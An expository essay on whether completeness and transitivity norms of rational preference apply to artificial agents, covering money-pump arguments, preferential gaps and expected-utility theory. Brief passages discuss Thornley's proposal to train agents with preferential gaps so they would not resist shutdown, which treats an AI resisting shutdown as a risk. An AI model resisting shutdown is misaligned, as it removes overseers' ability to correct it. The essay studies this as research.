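# Whether completeness and transitivity norms of rational preference apply to artificial agents' objectives

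## What completeness and transitivity require, and what it means for a machine to satisfy them

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its wants and beliefs, places two conditions on preferences called completeness and transitivity. Completeness requires an agent to rank any two options, if only as equals. Transitivity requires, for example, that someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as milk, also likes tea at least as much as milk. An agent that meets both conditions has a single ranking of all its options, possibly with ties, and most of the mathematics of rational choice starts from such a ranking.

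Economists and philosophers developed the arguments for these norms with people in mind. Writers on artificial intelligence later applied the norms to machines, variously as a standard of rationality, a prediction of how capable systems will behave, or a rule for designing their objectives. Much of the disagreement that followed depends on details of the definitions, particularly what it means to have no preference between two things.

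### Weak preference and the two norms

Decision theorists usually start from weak preference. They write A ≽ B when the agent takes A to be at least as good as B. Two other relations follow from it, as *Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out. The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The agent is indifferent between them (A ∼ B) when both hold. The norms are conditions on weak preference:

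- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: for any A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Neither completeness nor transitivity implies the other. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a paper on choice under uncertainty, notes that multi-utility models give up completeness and keep transitivity, while models of regret do the reverse. A multi-utility model might score each option on two scales, such as market value and sentimental value, and let A ≽ B hold only when A scores at least as high as B on both. Weak preference is then transitive because "at least as high" is transitive on each scale. But if one option has higher market value and the other has higher sentimental value, the model leaves the pair unranked.

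Acyclicity, a weaker condition than transitivity that comes up often in this literature, forbids only chains of strict preference that return to their starting point, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Transitivity rules out all such loops, but an agent can avoid them and still violate transitivity. The entry *Preferences* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classic example of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the cup before, starting from none. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between each cup and the next, so transitivity requires the drinker to rate the cup with 999 grains at least as high as the cup with none. But the drinker strictly prefers the unsweetened cup. This violates transitivity without creating a loop, as long as all the drinker's strict preferences are for less sugar over more. An experiment that looks only for loops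 therefore tests acyclicity and can miss violations of transitivity.

### Preferential gaps and the sweetening test

Completeness can seem too modest to dispute, because an agent given two options will respond somehow, even if only by doing nothing. The textbook section *Preferences and Utility*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defends the axiom on the grounds that an agent must act, and by acting it explicitly or implicitly prefers one outcome to the other.

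The problem with this defence is that an agent can lack a strict preference in two ways. It can be indifferent between A and B, or it can have a preferential gap, where neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, which completeness forbids. Nobody can tell the two apart from a single choice. The usual way to distinguish them is to improve one option slightly and check whether the agent now prefers it to the other.

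Someone with no strict preference between two pots of ten dollars will prefer one as soon as it gains an eleventh dollar. That person was indifferent between the pots. Someone may also have no strict preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, but still have none after a dollar is taped to the egg. That person has a preferential gap. *The shutdown problem*, an essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, bases its definitions on this test. An agent is indifferent if its lack of preference is sensitive to every sweetening (any change that makes an option better by the agent's lights) and every souring, and has a gap if its lack of preference survives at least one such change. Thornley's example is a choice between careers as an accountant and a clown, where modest changes to either salary leave most people still undecided.

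The test works because of transitivity. Suppose A ∼ B, and let A+ be a sweetened version of A, so that A+ ≻ A. Since A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, transitivity gives A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ held as well, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ together would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. So A+ ≻ B, and the improvement has to settle the choice. (The coffee drinker shows why the assumption is needed. Indifference that does not chain can also survive a small improvement, so an agent's failure to respond is evidence of a gap only if its weak preferences are transitive.)

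Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. The agent has no strict preference between A+ and B, or between B and A, yet it strictly prefers A+ to A. Lacking a strict preference is therefore not a transitive relation when there are gaps, and it does not mean that the agent ranks two options equally. This pattern doesn't violate the transitivity norm, because the agent does not weakly prefer A+ to B or B to A. The norm applies only where weak preferences exist, so an agent can have gaps everywhere and still satisfy it.

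The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences sorts gaps by whether the agent could fill them. Some gaps have only one possible resolution, which the agent would reach with more information or reflection. Others could be resolved in several ways, and nothing in the agent's present attitudes determines which. A third kind has no resolution, because the agent cannot weigh the advantages against each other. The entry's example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. A complete ranking obtained by filling the gaps is called a completion. Someone who constructs one is discovering the agent's preferences if the agent only lacked information, but is closer to inventing them in a case like the pyramids.

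How easily preferences can have gaps depends on what a preference is. Most philosophers treat it as a judgement that explains choice, and an agent can plainly lack a judgement. If preferences are just choices, then according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, completeness holds automatically, provided that the agent has to choose. That is right if each single choice counts as a preference, but not on every behavioural definition. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines preference by behaviour alone. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. An agent that picks the egg on some trials and the album on others, and goes on mixing after a dollar is added to the egg, therefore has a gap. This definition is convenient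 for machines, because claims about their inner judgements are hard to check. It also means that having to act guarantees only that the agent will pick something, not that its preferences are complete.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive if and only if every option can be assigned a number so that a strictly preferred option gets a higher number and options the agent is indifferent between get equal numbers. These numbers show only the order of the options. Doubling them all, or squaring them if they are all positive, represents the same preferences, so it makes no sense to average them.

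Averages matter as soon as outcomes are uncertain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to get numbers that support them, by considering preferences over lotteries. Write pA + (1−p)C for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. In one standard version the theorem has four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are two of them, now applied to lotteries, and the others are these:

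- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and the lottery pA + (1−p)C.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then for any C and any p above 0 and up to 1, pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same third prospect into both sides does not change the preference.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, with one number u(O) for each outcome O, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

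EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

An agent of this kind is an expected utility maximiser. Its utility function u is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how utilities are derived from preferences. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0, then u(Bangkok) is the chance of Cardiff in the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that the traveller finds exactly as good as Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, u(Bangkok) = 3/4. This procedure relies on completeness, because it assumes that for every probability the traveller prefers Bangkok, prefers the lottery or is indifferent. A traveller with incomplete preferences might prefer Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is below 60 per cent, prefer the lottery when it is above 90 per cent,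 and have no view in between, in which case no single number describes what Bangkok is worth to that traveller.

The theorem states which preferences have a certain mathematical representation. It does not show that an agent should satisfy the axioms, or that violating them leads to loss, exploitation or bad bargains. Those conclusions need a separate argument. Nor does the theorem imply that an expected utility maximiser calculates anything, only that its choices fit the formula. Because the theorem holds in both directions, an agent with even one preferential gap is not an expected utility maximiser. Such an agent's preferences can still be described mathematically. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume that every two alternatives are comparable.

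### Three questions about machines

A person who says that an artificial agent "should" have complete and transitive preferences may mean quite different things.

One claim about rationality is that an agent with incomplete or intransitive preferences is making a mistake by its own standards, whether it is biological or artificial. The best-known argument for this claim uses a money pump, a series of choices that leads such an agent to a foreseeable sure loss.

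Another is a forecast about what training and competition will produce. According to the coherence argument, capable machines will avoid courses of action that are worse than an available alternative in some respect they care about and better in none, and will therefore behave as expected utility maximisers. This forecast could be false even if the norms bind every rational agent, since a capable machine might be somewhat irrational. Machines might also satisfy the norms even if the norms bind no one.

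The remaining question is whether the people who build artificial agents should make them satisfy the norms. The answer depends partly on what the agents are for and what happens when they go wrong. Thornley and colleagues want to train agents to have gaps in their preferences, because they think an agent with no preference between earlier and later shutdown would have no reason to resist being shut down. Somebody could accept that proposal and still hold that the resulting agent is irrational. So proving that gaps are irrational, or that they are permissible, would not settle whether to build agents that have them.

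### What a machine's preferences are

The word "preferences" is also ambiguous when applied to a machine. It can refer to the machine's training objective, its dispositions to choose, or the rankings it states when asked.

The training objective is what the designers' procedure rewards, often through a reward function that gives each outcome one number. An objective defined by such a function is complete and transitive by construction. If r(A) is the number for outcome A, the objective ranks A at least as high as B when r(A) ≥ r(B). This ranking is complete because, of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. It is transitive because if r(A) ≥ r(B) and r(B) ≥ r(C), then r(A) ≥ r(C). No choice of numbers can therefore leave two outcomes unranked. If the egg and the album get 5 points each, they are tied, and adding 0.01 for the dollar makes the egg rank higher. If their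 scores differ, one already ranks higher. A designer who wants to leave the pair unranked needs something richer than one number per outcome, such as the two scales described earlier.

The completeness of an objective is therefore no evidence that the values behind it are complete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) traces the problem to data collection. Developers align AI systems using people's comparisons between alternatives, but those people generally have to choose one and cannot report that the two are incomparable.

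An agent's dispositions to choose can differ from its objective's ranking, because training shapes behaviour without copying that ranking into the agent. Even an agent that does as well as possible by its objective can have gaps in its preferences, if the objective scores something larger than the options in front of the agent. For example, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a small grid over a series of runs, where a run earns less if the agent has often chosen runs of that length before. Every series gets a numerical reward, so the objective ranks series completely. But the agent cannot tell one run in the series from another, and the best policy is to choose at random between short and long runs while collecting as much as possible within each. In one grid, that means choosing with equal probability between a short run with a prize of 2 and a long run with a prize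 of 3.

The relation between objective and behaviour is harder to trace in language models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, then had them do the version they chose. At equal output length, the models generally chose the short version more often for tedious work, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, so Wang and colleagues conclude that training objectives do not easily explain this disposition. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on a general picture of what developers reward, and comparing the models' choices with the actual reward functions would provide stronger evidence.

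Stated rankings can differ from both. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then had them choose between actions in written dilemmas where those values conflict. The agreement between the two rankings depended heavily on which answers were allowed. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 once the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions. When those answers were also available in the dilemmas, many models used them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. Forcing a choice had hidden much of this indecision. It is unclear how much of it was due to preferential gaps, because "equal preference" is a report of indifference, "depends" may only mean that the question lacks detail, and nobody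 ran a sweetening test.

Some researchers also disagree about which experiments measure dispositions at all. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) counts a model's decisions in concrete, detailed scenarios as revealed preferences, in contrast to the principles the model endorses in general terms. Wang and colleagues object that the scenarios in that study were hypothetical, so the models were still only saying what they would do. The same objection applies to written dilemmas like those Mahajan and colleagues used. That leaves fairly few results that bear directly on what a model does when it has to carry out the task it chooses.

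The training objective is also a proxy, a measure or target that designers use in place of what matters to the people it is meant to serve. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stood for once an agent or a training process optimises it strongly. The proxy may have been a good guide in the situations where its designers checked it, but strong optimisation leads to situations where a high score no longer reflects real value.

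## How the two norms were defended and doubted for people, 1944 to 2022

Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw little need to defend transitivity, which they called "a plausible and generally accepted property". Baumann (2022) quotes and disputes this description in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*. Completeness had more critics, including some people who built theories on it. Over the following decades, philosophers and economists tried to show that reason requires both norms. They found better arguments for transitivity, or at least for the part of it that forbids cycles. But the most careful defence of the full transitivity norm uses completeness as a premise, so doubts about completeness also count against that defence.

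### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts out owning A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and $1. The agent accepts because it prefers C to A by more than $1. The trader then offers B for C and another $1, and finally A for B and another $1, and the agent accepts both times for the same reason. It now owns A again and has $3 less. If the loss hasn't changed its preferences, the trader can repeat the trades.

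According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Ramsey pointed out in the 1920s that a cunning bettor could take money, whatever happened, from someone who broke certain laws of preference and probability. The version about preferences alone comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955). *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* credits Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring it. In their example, Mr S. can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, since in each case the higher rank outweighs $500. But he prefers assistant to full, since $1,000 outweighs the rank. The head of department lets him move from the assistant post to the associate one for $25, then to the full professorship for another $25. The head then remarks that Mr S. would rather be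 an assistant professor, and offers to move him back to that post.

Davidson and colleagues end the story there and put more weight on a simpler complaint. A rational choice, they say, selects an option to which the agent prefers no other, but Mr S. would rather have a different post whichever one he takes. This complaint is weaker than it looks, because indifference doesn't guide choice either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and that doesn't make it irrational. Unlike indifference, the pump involves a loss by the agent's own standards.

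The loss occurs only if the agent is willing to give up something it values for each swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) explicitly assumes that an agent that strictly prefers X to Y also prefers some slightly worse version of X, labeled X−, to Y. X− can be worse in any respect the agent cares about. Money is a convenient example, but an agent that doesn't care about money does nothing irrational by giving it away.

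### An agent that looks ahead

The pump as described works on someone who treats every offer as the last. An agent that knows all three offers are coming can use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account when making earlier ones.

Such an agent would accept the first trade and refuse the second, although people often state the objection as if it would refuse the first. At the last offer the agent would swap B for A, so accepting the second offer means ending up with A and $3 less, while refusing it means keeping C and being $1 down. The agent prefers C to A, so it would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore amounts to buying C for $1, which the agent wants to do. It trades once and ends up with something it prefers to what it had, so nobody has exploited it.

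Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers, which he calls the Upfront Money Pump and first published with Wlodek Rabinowicz in 2020. Let A− be A minus a small payment, so that the agent prefers A to A− and A− to B. The agent owns A and knows in advance that it will face up to three offers, and that accepting any of them ends the series:

1. A− for A (in effect, a small fee for being left alone)
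2. B for A
3. C for A

The agent could keep A for free by refusing all three offers, but it reasons backward from the last one. At offer 3 it would accept, because it prefers C to A. At offer 2 it would therefore be choosing between B now and C later, and it prefers B. At offer 1 it is choosing between A− now and B later, and it prefers A−, so it pays for something it already owned. Foresight does not help, because the agent foresees that it would give A away later. If every preference in the cycle would hold despite a difference of a penny, Gustafsson can lengthen the series until the agent pays over a million dollars.

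A standard worry about backward induction is that an agent may have no reason to expect itself to choose sensibly at a stage it could reach only by making a mistake. The Upfront Money Pump answers this worry with the rule that accepting ends the series. Because each recommended choice ends the series, Gustafsson assumes only that the agent is rational, and trusts itself to be, at the stages it can reach without error.

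The argument is meant to apply even to agents who never meet such a trader. Gustafsson holds that whether an agent is rational cannot depend on luck, so preferences that would force it into a sure loss in one possible situation are irrational in every situation. Someone who thinks rationality means doing well in the situations one actually meets can reject this premise. On that view, the money pump shows only that cyclic preferences are a liability for agents who do meet such a trader.

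### Keeping to a plan

A cyclic agent could also decide at the start to refuse all three offers, and then do so. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and it leaves the agent with A at no cost.

By offer 3, the offers of A− and B have passed, and the agent must choose between A and C. It strictly prefers C, but its plan requires it to take A, with nothing further to gain. The plan protects the agent only by making it act against its strict preference at the moment of choice, which Gustafsson considers irrational in itself.

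Defenders of resolute choice have tried to avoid this result. Some suggest that adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it no longer prefers C to A. But then the agent has given up its cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show it should do. Another suggestion is that the agent cares about the plan itself, and prefers having A and keeping its resolution to having C and breaking it. Gustafsson replies that caring about this for its own sake is irrational, because the reasons for making the plan no longer apply. This reply is more contestable, since many people do value keeping their resolutions, and he acknowledges that it limits what an agent may want in a way that purely formal decision theory does not. Still, this is an awkward way to defend cycles, because someone who values keeping resolutions faces different options from the original A and C,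 and their preferences among those options may contain no cycle.

### Cycles with good reasons behind them

The money pump argument implies that something is wrong with a cycle of preferences, but it does not show which preference is at fault. Critics of transitivity start from cases in which every preference in the cycle looks well founded.

Baumann describes a man called Fred, who is choosing lunch. A slice of pizza costs $2, a plate of spaghetti $4 and a saltimbocca $6. Fred hardly notices a difference of $2, but a difference of $4 matters to him. Baumann scores each comparison by adding the difference in taste to the difference in price, as Fred sees them:

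| Comparison | Taste | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti instead of pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca instead of spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza instead of saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every total is positive, so Fred prefers spaghetti to pizza, saltimbocca to spaghetti, and pizza to saltimbocca. The taste scores add up (two steps of 0.3 make 0.6), but the price scores do not. Baumann argues that Fred cannot do better, so no one can say he ought to. On this view, transitivity applies only to preferences that rest on a single criterion, or on several criteria whose scores all add up. The obvious reply is that Fred can do better by noticing that two differences of $2 make a difference of $4, and no longer treating each as nothing.

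In the 1990s, the philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels developed a more troubling kind of case, known as a spectrum argument. They were mainly concerned with whether "better than" is transitive, but the same cases apply to preferences. A simple version has 21 possible pains. The first is a year of agony, and each of the others is slightly milder than the one before it but lasts twice as long. The last is a faint itch that lasts 2²⁰ years, a little over a million.

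Most people would accept that a slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts twice as long, so they prefer the first pain to the second, the second to the third, and so on down to the itch. But most people would also rather have a faint itch, for however long, than a year of agony. These preferences form a loop with 21 members, so they violate acyclicity as well as transitivity. Unlike the coffee drinker, who could not tell apart neighbouring cups that differed by a grain of sugar, the sufferer can notice the difference at each step and has a clear preference.

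The main reply is that at least one of these preferences must be mistaken, however natural they all seem. Suppose the badness of a pain is its severity multiplied by its duration. Doubling the duration then makes things worse only if severity falls by less than half. If it falls by 40 per cent at each of the 20 steps, badness grows by a factor of 1.2 each time, and the million years of itching come out about 38 times as bad as the year of agony. Nobody can imagine a million years of anything, so the sense that this result is absurd may be weak evidence against it. Accepting the result removes the cycle. Someone who remains sure that the agony is worse can also remove the cycle by rejecting one of the steps, perhaps the one where the pain stops preventing sleep or thought and its severity falls sharply.

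Temkin would object that this calculation gives every pain a fixed amount of badness, whereas he thinks how bad an outcome is can depend on what it is compared with. Arithmetic cannot settle that disagreement without assuming one of the two views.

Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer has a similar structure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a man wears a device with 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one, which adds a negligible amount of pain and earns him $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Each increase looks worth taking, yet at the top he would have $10 million and would gladly give it all back to return to 0. Gustafsson treats this as another case of cyclic preferences, which the money pump has already shown to be irrational. That won't satisfy someone who finds every preference in the cycle compelling, but a person who keeps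 all of these preferences would, in the right circumstances, pay for what they could have had for nothing.

### Doubts about completeness

Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He thought all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a norm. He questioned whether rationality requires someone to make a definite comparison between every pair of lotteries.

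Davidson and colleagues had raised a similar doubt seven years earlier. They wondered whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, so they applied the axiom only within a set of alternatives that the agent can compare. This restriction preserves the axiom but doesn't help someone who has to choose between a sculpture and an opera.

In the 1980s the philosopher Joseph Raz offered what he called a mark of incommensurability, a sign that two goods have no common measure. Neither good is better than the other, yet something can be better than one of them without being better than the other. This is the sweetening test applied to values. The philosopher Ruth Chang agrees that such goods are not equal but argues that they may still be comparable by being "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal that resembles rough equality. The disagreement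 matters less for the completeness axiom than for the theory of value, because the axiom allows only the usual three relations. Bales, Cohen and Handfield treat parity and incomparability as the same in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*.

Bales and colleagues argue that gaps in preference can be rational. In their main example, your mother is about to drown in a flood and your father is about to be buried by an avalanche. You can save only one of them, and you have no preference. You then remember that the government gives free grief counselling to the relatives of flood victims, which you would receive if you saved your father. You would rather have the counselling than not, so saving your father is now slightly better than it was. If the two options had been equally good, you would now be obliged to save him, which seems plainly wrong. They make the same point with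 a choice between bowling and a picnic, where a ten-cent rise in the tram fare to the picnic need not make you prefer bowling.

They also argue that completeness demands too much, because there are infinitely many possible outcomes, people have finite minds, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. *Money-Pump Arguments* has a good answer. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. A calculator can add any two numbers it can display without storing all the sums, and a person could likewise have a method for ranking options without having ranked them all. This answers the argument from finite minds but not the case of the two parents, where the person has made the comparison and still has no ranking.

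### Choice or judgment

The economist Michael Mandler argued that the usual defences of the two norms do not fit together, because they rely on different ideas of what a preference is. Yasgur's *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences* (2011) sets out Mandler's argument.

The standard argument for completeness treats preferences as choices. If choosing neither x nor y would lead to something much worse, a person will pick one of them, whatever x and y are. The standard argument for transitivity, the money pump, treats preferences as judgments about what would make the agent better off. The agent pays for each swap because it judges the new item better. But someone who picks x only to avoid a disaster has not judged x better than y. Each argument may work for its own kind of preference, but neither shows that a single kind satisfies both norms.

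Which norm a person violates can depend on which reading is used. The person with a gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would choose the free egg over the same egg for $1. Between the free egg and the album, they might happen to pick the album, and between the album and the egg for $1, they might happen to pick the egg. If preferences are choices, this person's preferences are complete but form a cycle, which violates transitivity. If preferences are judgments, the person has one preference and two gaps, which violates completeness but not transitivity.

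The economist Amartya Sen had found a related problem in the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced to explain behaviour without appealing to mental states. The theory requires choices to be consistent with each other. As Yasgur recounts, Sen asked why they should be if there is no underlying attitude for them to be consistent with.

Mandler's argument does not rule out a single defence of both norms, but a defender who starts from judgments needs a new argument for completeness, because forced choices no longer support it. An obvious candidate is a money-pump argument against gaps in preference.

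### Chang's money pump for gaps

The simplest such pump, usually associated with Chang, needs only three options. The agent prefers A to A− but does not rank B against either. It starts with A and knows which offers are coming.

```
Start with A
 ├── keep A ................... ends with A
 └── swap A for B
      ├── keep B .............. ends with B
      └── swap B for A− ....... ends with A−
```

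The agent has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so it may swap A for B and then B for A−. It would then have A− when it could have kept A.

This pump is non-forcing because the agent's preferences permit both swaps but require neither. The agent can keep A, or take B and stop there, without losing anything or acting against its preferences. The trader also takes a risk, since the agent may keep B. In the Upfront Money Pump, by contrast, a cyclic agent that follows its preferences has to pay.

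Bales and colleagues describe a version of the money pump that can repeat forever. The agent has no preference between A and B, or between A and B+, an improved version of B, but it strictly prefers B+ to B. It swaps A for B, pays ten cents to exchange B for B+, swaps B+ for A, and starts again. Ten rounds cost it a dollar. Its preferences require only the exchange of B for B+, so it can refuse either of the other swaps. Bales and colleagues suggest that such an agent might protect itself by planning or by considering its past choices, but they leave those choice rules for others to work out.

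### A forcing pump for gaps

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson tries to turn this into a pump that the agent cannot avoid. When an agent swaps A for B and then B for A−, Gustafsson thinks the second swap can't be the mistake, because by then A is gone and the agent prefers neither B nor A− to the other. So the mistake must be the first swap. And whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent does afterwards, so swapping A for B was a mistake even if the agent then keeps B.

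This leads to a rule of precaution, which forbids an agent to give something up for a path that may end in a worse version of it and cannot end in anything the agent prefers to it. An agent that follows this rule keeps A in Chang's pump and so avoids exploitation. Gustafsson then designs another pump to exploit such an agent.

Suppose it owns the egg, and its gap between egg and album is wide enough that losing a dollar or two leaves it open. It will face up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series. If it refuses them all, it keeps the egg for free. Again the agent reasons from the end:

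- Offer 4 is the album at a cost of $1. The alternative is the free egg. The agent prefers neither, so it might do either.
- Offer 3 is the album for free. Refusing could end with the album at a cost of $1, which is worse, or with the egg, which is no better. By the rule of precaution, the agent would accept.
- Offer 2 is to pay $2 and keep the egg. Refusing would lead to the free album. The agent prefers neither, so it might do either.
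- Offer 1 is to pay $1 and keep the egg. Refusing could end with the egg at a cost of $2, which is worse, or with the album, which is no better. By the rule of precaution, the agent accepts.

So the agent pays a dollar for its own egg. This argument is easier to resist than the argument against cycles. Suppose the agent decides at the start to refuse every offer. At offer 4, following the plan means keeping the egg instead of paying a dollar for the album. The agent doesn't prefer the album on those terms, so, unlike an agent with cyclic preferences, it can follow the plan without ever choosing against a strict preference.

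Gustafsson accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to keep to their plans whenever they have no preference for deviating, but he denies that rationality requires this. At offer 4 the agent has no preference between the two options, and the reasons for the original plan concerned an alternative that is no longer available, so it is hard to see why switching would be irrational. This is a fair point about what rationality forbids, but it doesn't settle whether an agent with gaps in its preferences must end up paying. Such an agent can have a settled habit of keeping to its plans even if nothing obliges it to have one.

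In another objection, which Gustafsson reports in a note, Rabinowicz treats an agent with a gap as undecided between two complete rankings. One ranks B first, then A, then A−, and the other ranks A first, then A−, then B. Swapping A for B is right on the first ranking, and swapping B for A− is right on the second, but doing both is wrong on either. So a sequence of choices could be irrational although no single choice in it is. Gustafsson answers that a requirement against such sequences would be useless, since it would never change what the agent should do at any given moment. Much of the case for completeness depends on this dispute. If an agent can judge its choices as a sequence, it has a reason to avoid A− after giving up A, and the argument for the rule of precaution loses a premise.

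### Why the other axioms wait for completeness

Gustafsson defends the four axioms of expected utility theory in a fixed order. His argument for completeness relies on none of the others. His argument for transitivity relies on completeness, his argument for independence on both, and his argument for continuity on all three. (For continuity he finds only something close to a money pump.)

Gustafsson needs to rule out gaps before he can use a money pump to defend transitivity. An agent that weakly prefers A to B and B to C violates transitivity if it strictly prefers C to A or has a gap between them. A pump can exploit the strict preference, because the agent will accept C in exchange for A. If the agent has a gap instead, it may keep A, and the pump then fails.

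He also has to deal with agents whose preferences contain no strict cycle. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between C and A. The Upfront Money Pump fails because nothing compels this agent to swap A for C. Now let A− be a slightly worse version of A that the agent still prefers to B. Since the agent is indifferent between C and A, it should prefer C to A−. It then prefers A− to B, B to C and C to A−, which is a strict cycle, so the pump works. This derivation depends on a slight worsening turning indifference into preference, which need not happen if the agent has a preferential gap between C and A instead.

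*Money-Pump Arguments* concedes that this step is a special case of transitivity, so the argument partly assumes its conclusion. Gustafsson offers another route that avoids the problem by using three gambles on the same uncertain event:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose the agent strictly prefers A to B, and weakly prefers B to C and C to A. Gamble 1 gives something strictly better than gamble 2 in state 1 and something at least as good in the other two states, so the agent should prefer gamble 1. For the same reason, it should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3 and gamble 3 to gamble 1, which is again a strict cycle. This version replaces the questionable step with a principle about gambles that most people accept, but it still relies on completeness to rule out a gap between A and C at the outset.

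The defence of independence also depends partly on completeness. Without assuming completeness, Gustafsson gives a money pump against an agent that prefers A to B but reverses that preference when the same third prospect is mixed into both. Only completeness rules out an agent that prefers A to B but neither prefers one of the resulting lotteries nor is indifferent between them. Anyone who rejects his argument for completeness can therefore still rule out cycles and such reversals, but no longer has all the axioms from which expected utility follows.

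### What can replace a complete ranking

Giving up completeness does not mean giving up utility. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that an agent that satisfies the other standard axioms can be represented by a set of utility functions instead of a single one. Their result covers any finite set of prizes and many infinite ones. Write U for the set. The agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility:

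L ≽ M if and only if EUᵤ(L) ≥ EUᵤ(M) for every u in U

If the functions in U disagree about how to rank two options, the agent has a preferential gap between them. If U contains only one function, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. U is unique in a well-defined sense, much as a single utility function is unique apart from its zero and unit.

A small example, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Let U contain two functions:

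| Prospect | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 4 |
| Egg with a dollar | 11 | 5 |
| Album | 4 | 10 |
| Painting | 6 | 6 |
| Even chance of egg or album | 7 | 7 |

Both functions rank the egg with a dollar above the plain egg, so the agent prefers it. The functions disagree about the egg and the album, and they still disagree when the egg is sweetened with a dollar, so the gap in the agent's preferences remains. The agent also cannot rank the painting against the egg or the album, yet it strictly prefers a coin toss between the egg and the album to the painting, because the toss is worth 7 on both functions and the painting is worth 6. An agent with gaps can thus have definite preferences about risk, which the mathematics describes exactly.

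The representation keeps transitivity. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that once completeness has gone, transitivity should go as well, because it forces comparisons that the agent may have no basis for. His example is a teacher who knows three pupils' marks only as ranges:

| Pupil | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
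| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one pupil as better than another at a subject only if their ranges do not overlap. Ann is better than Bob at maths and level with him in English, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Carol is better than Bob at maths but worse in English, so the teacher ranks those two equally. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. But transitivity requires the teacher to rank Ann at least as high as Carol. Bradley thinks the teacher may draw that conclusion but need not.

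The example depends heavily on the teacher judging Bob and Carol equal. A teacher who finds that each is better in one subject might more naturally leave that pair unranked too, and then transitivity would not be violated. But Bradley's general point, which doesn't depend on this example, is that an agent with no view about A and C shouldn't have to form one merely because it has views about A and B and about B and C.

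In place of transitivity he proposes a condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. An agent is Suzumura consistent if no chain of weak preferences leads back to its start through a strict one:

If A₁ ≽ A₂, A₂ ≽ A₃, and so on up to Aₙ, then it is not the case that Aₙ ≻ A₁.

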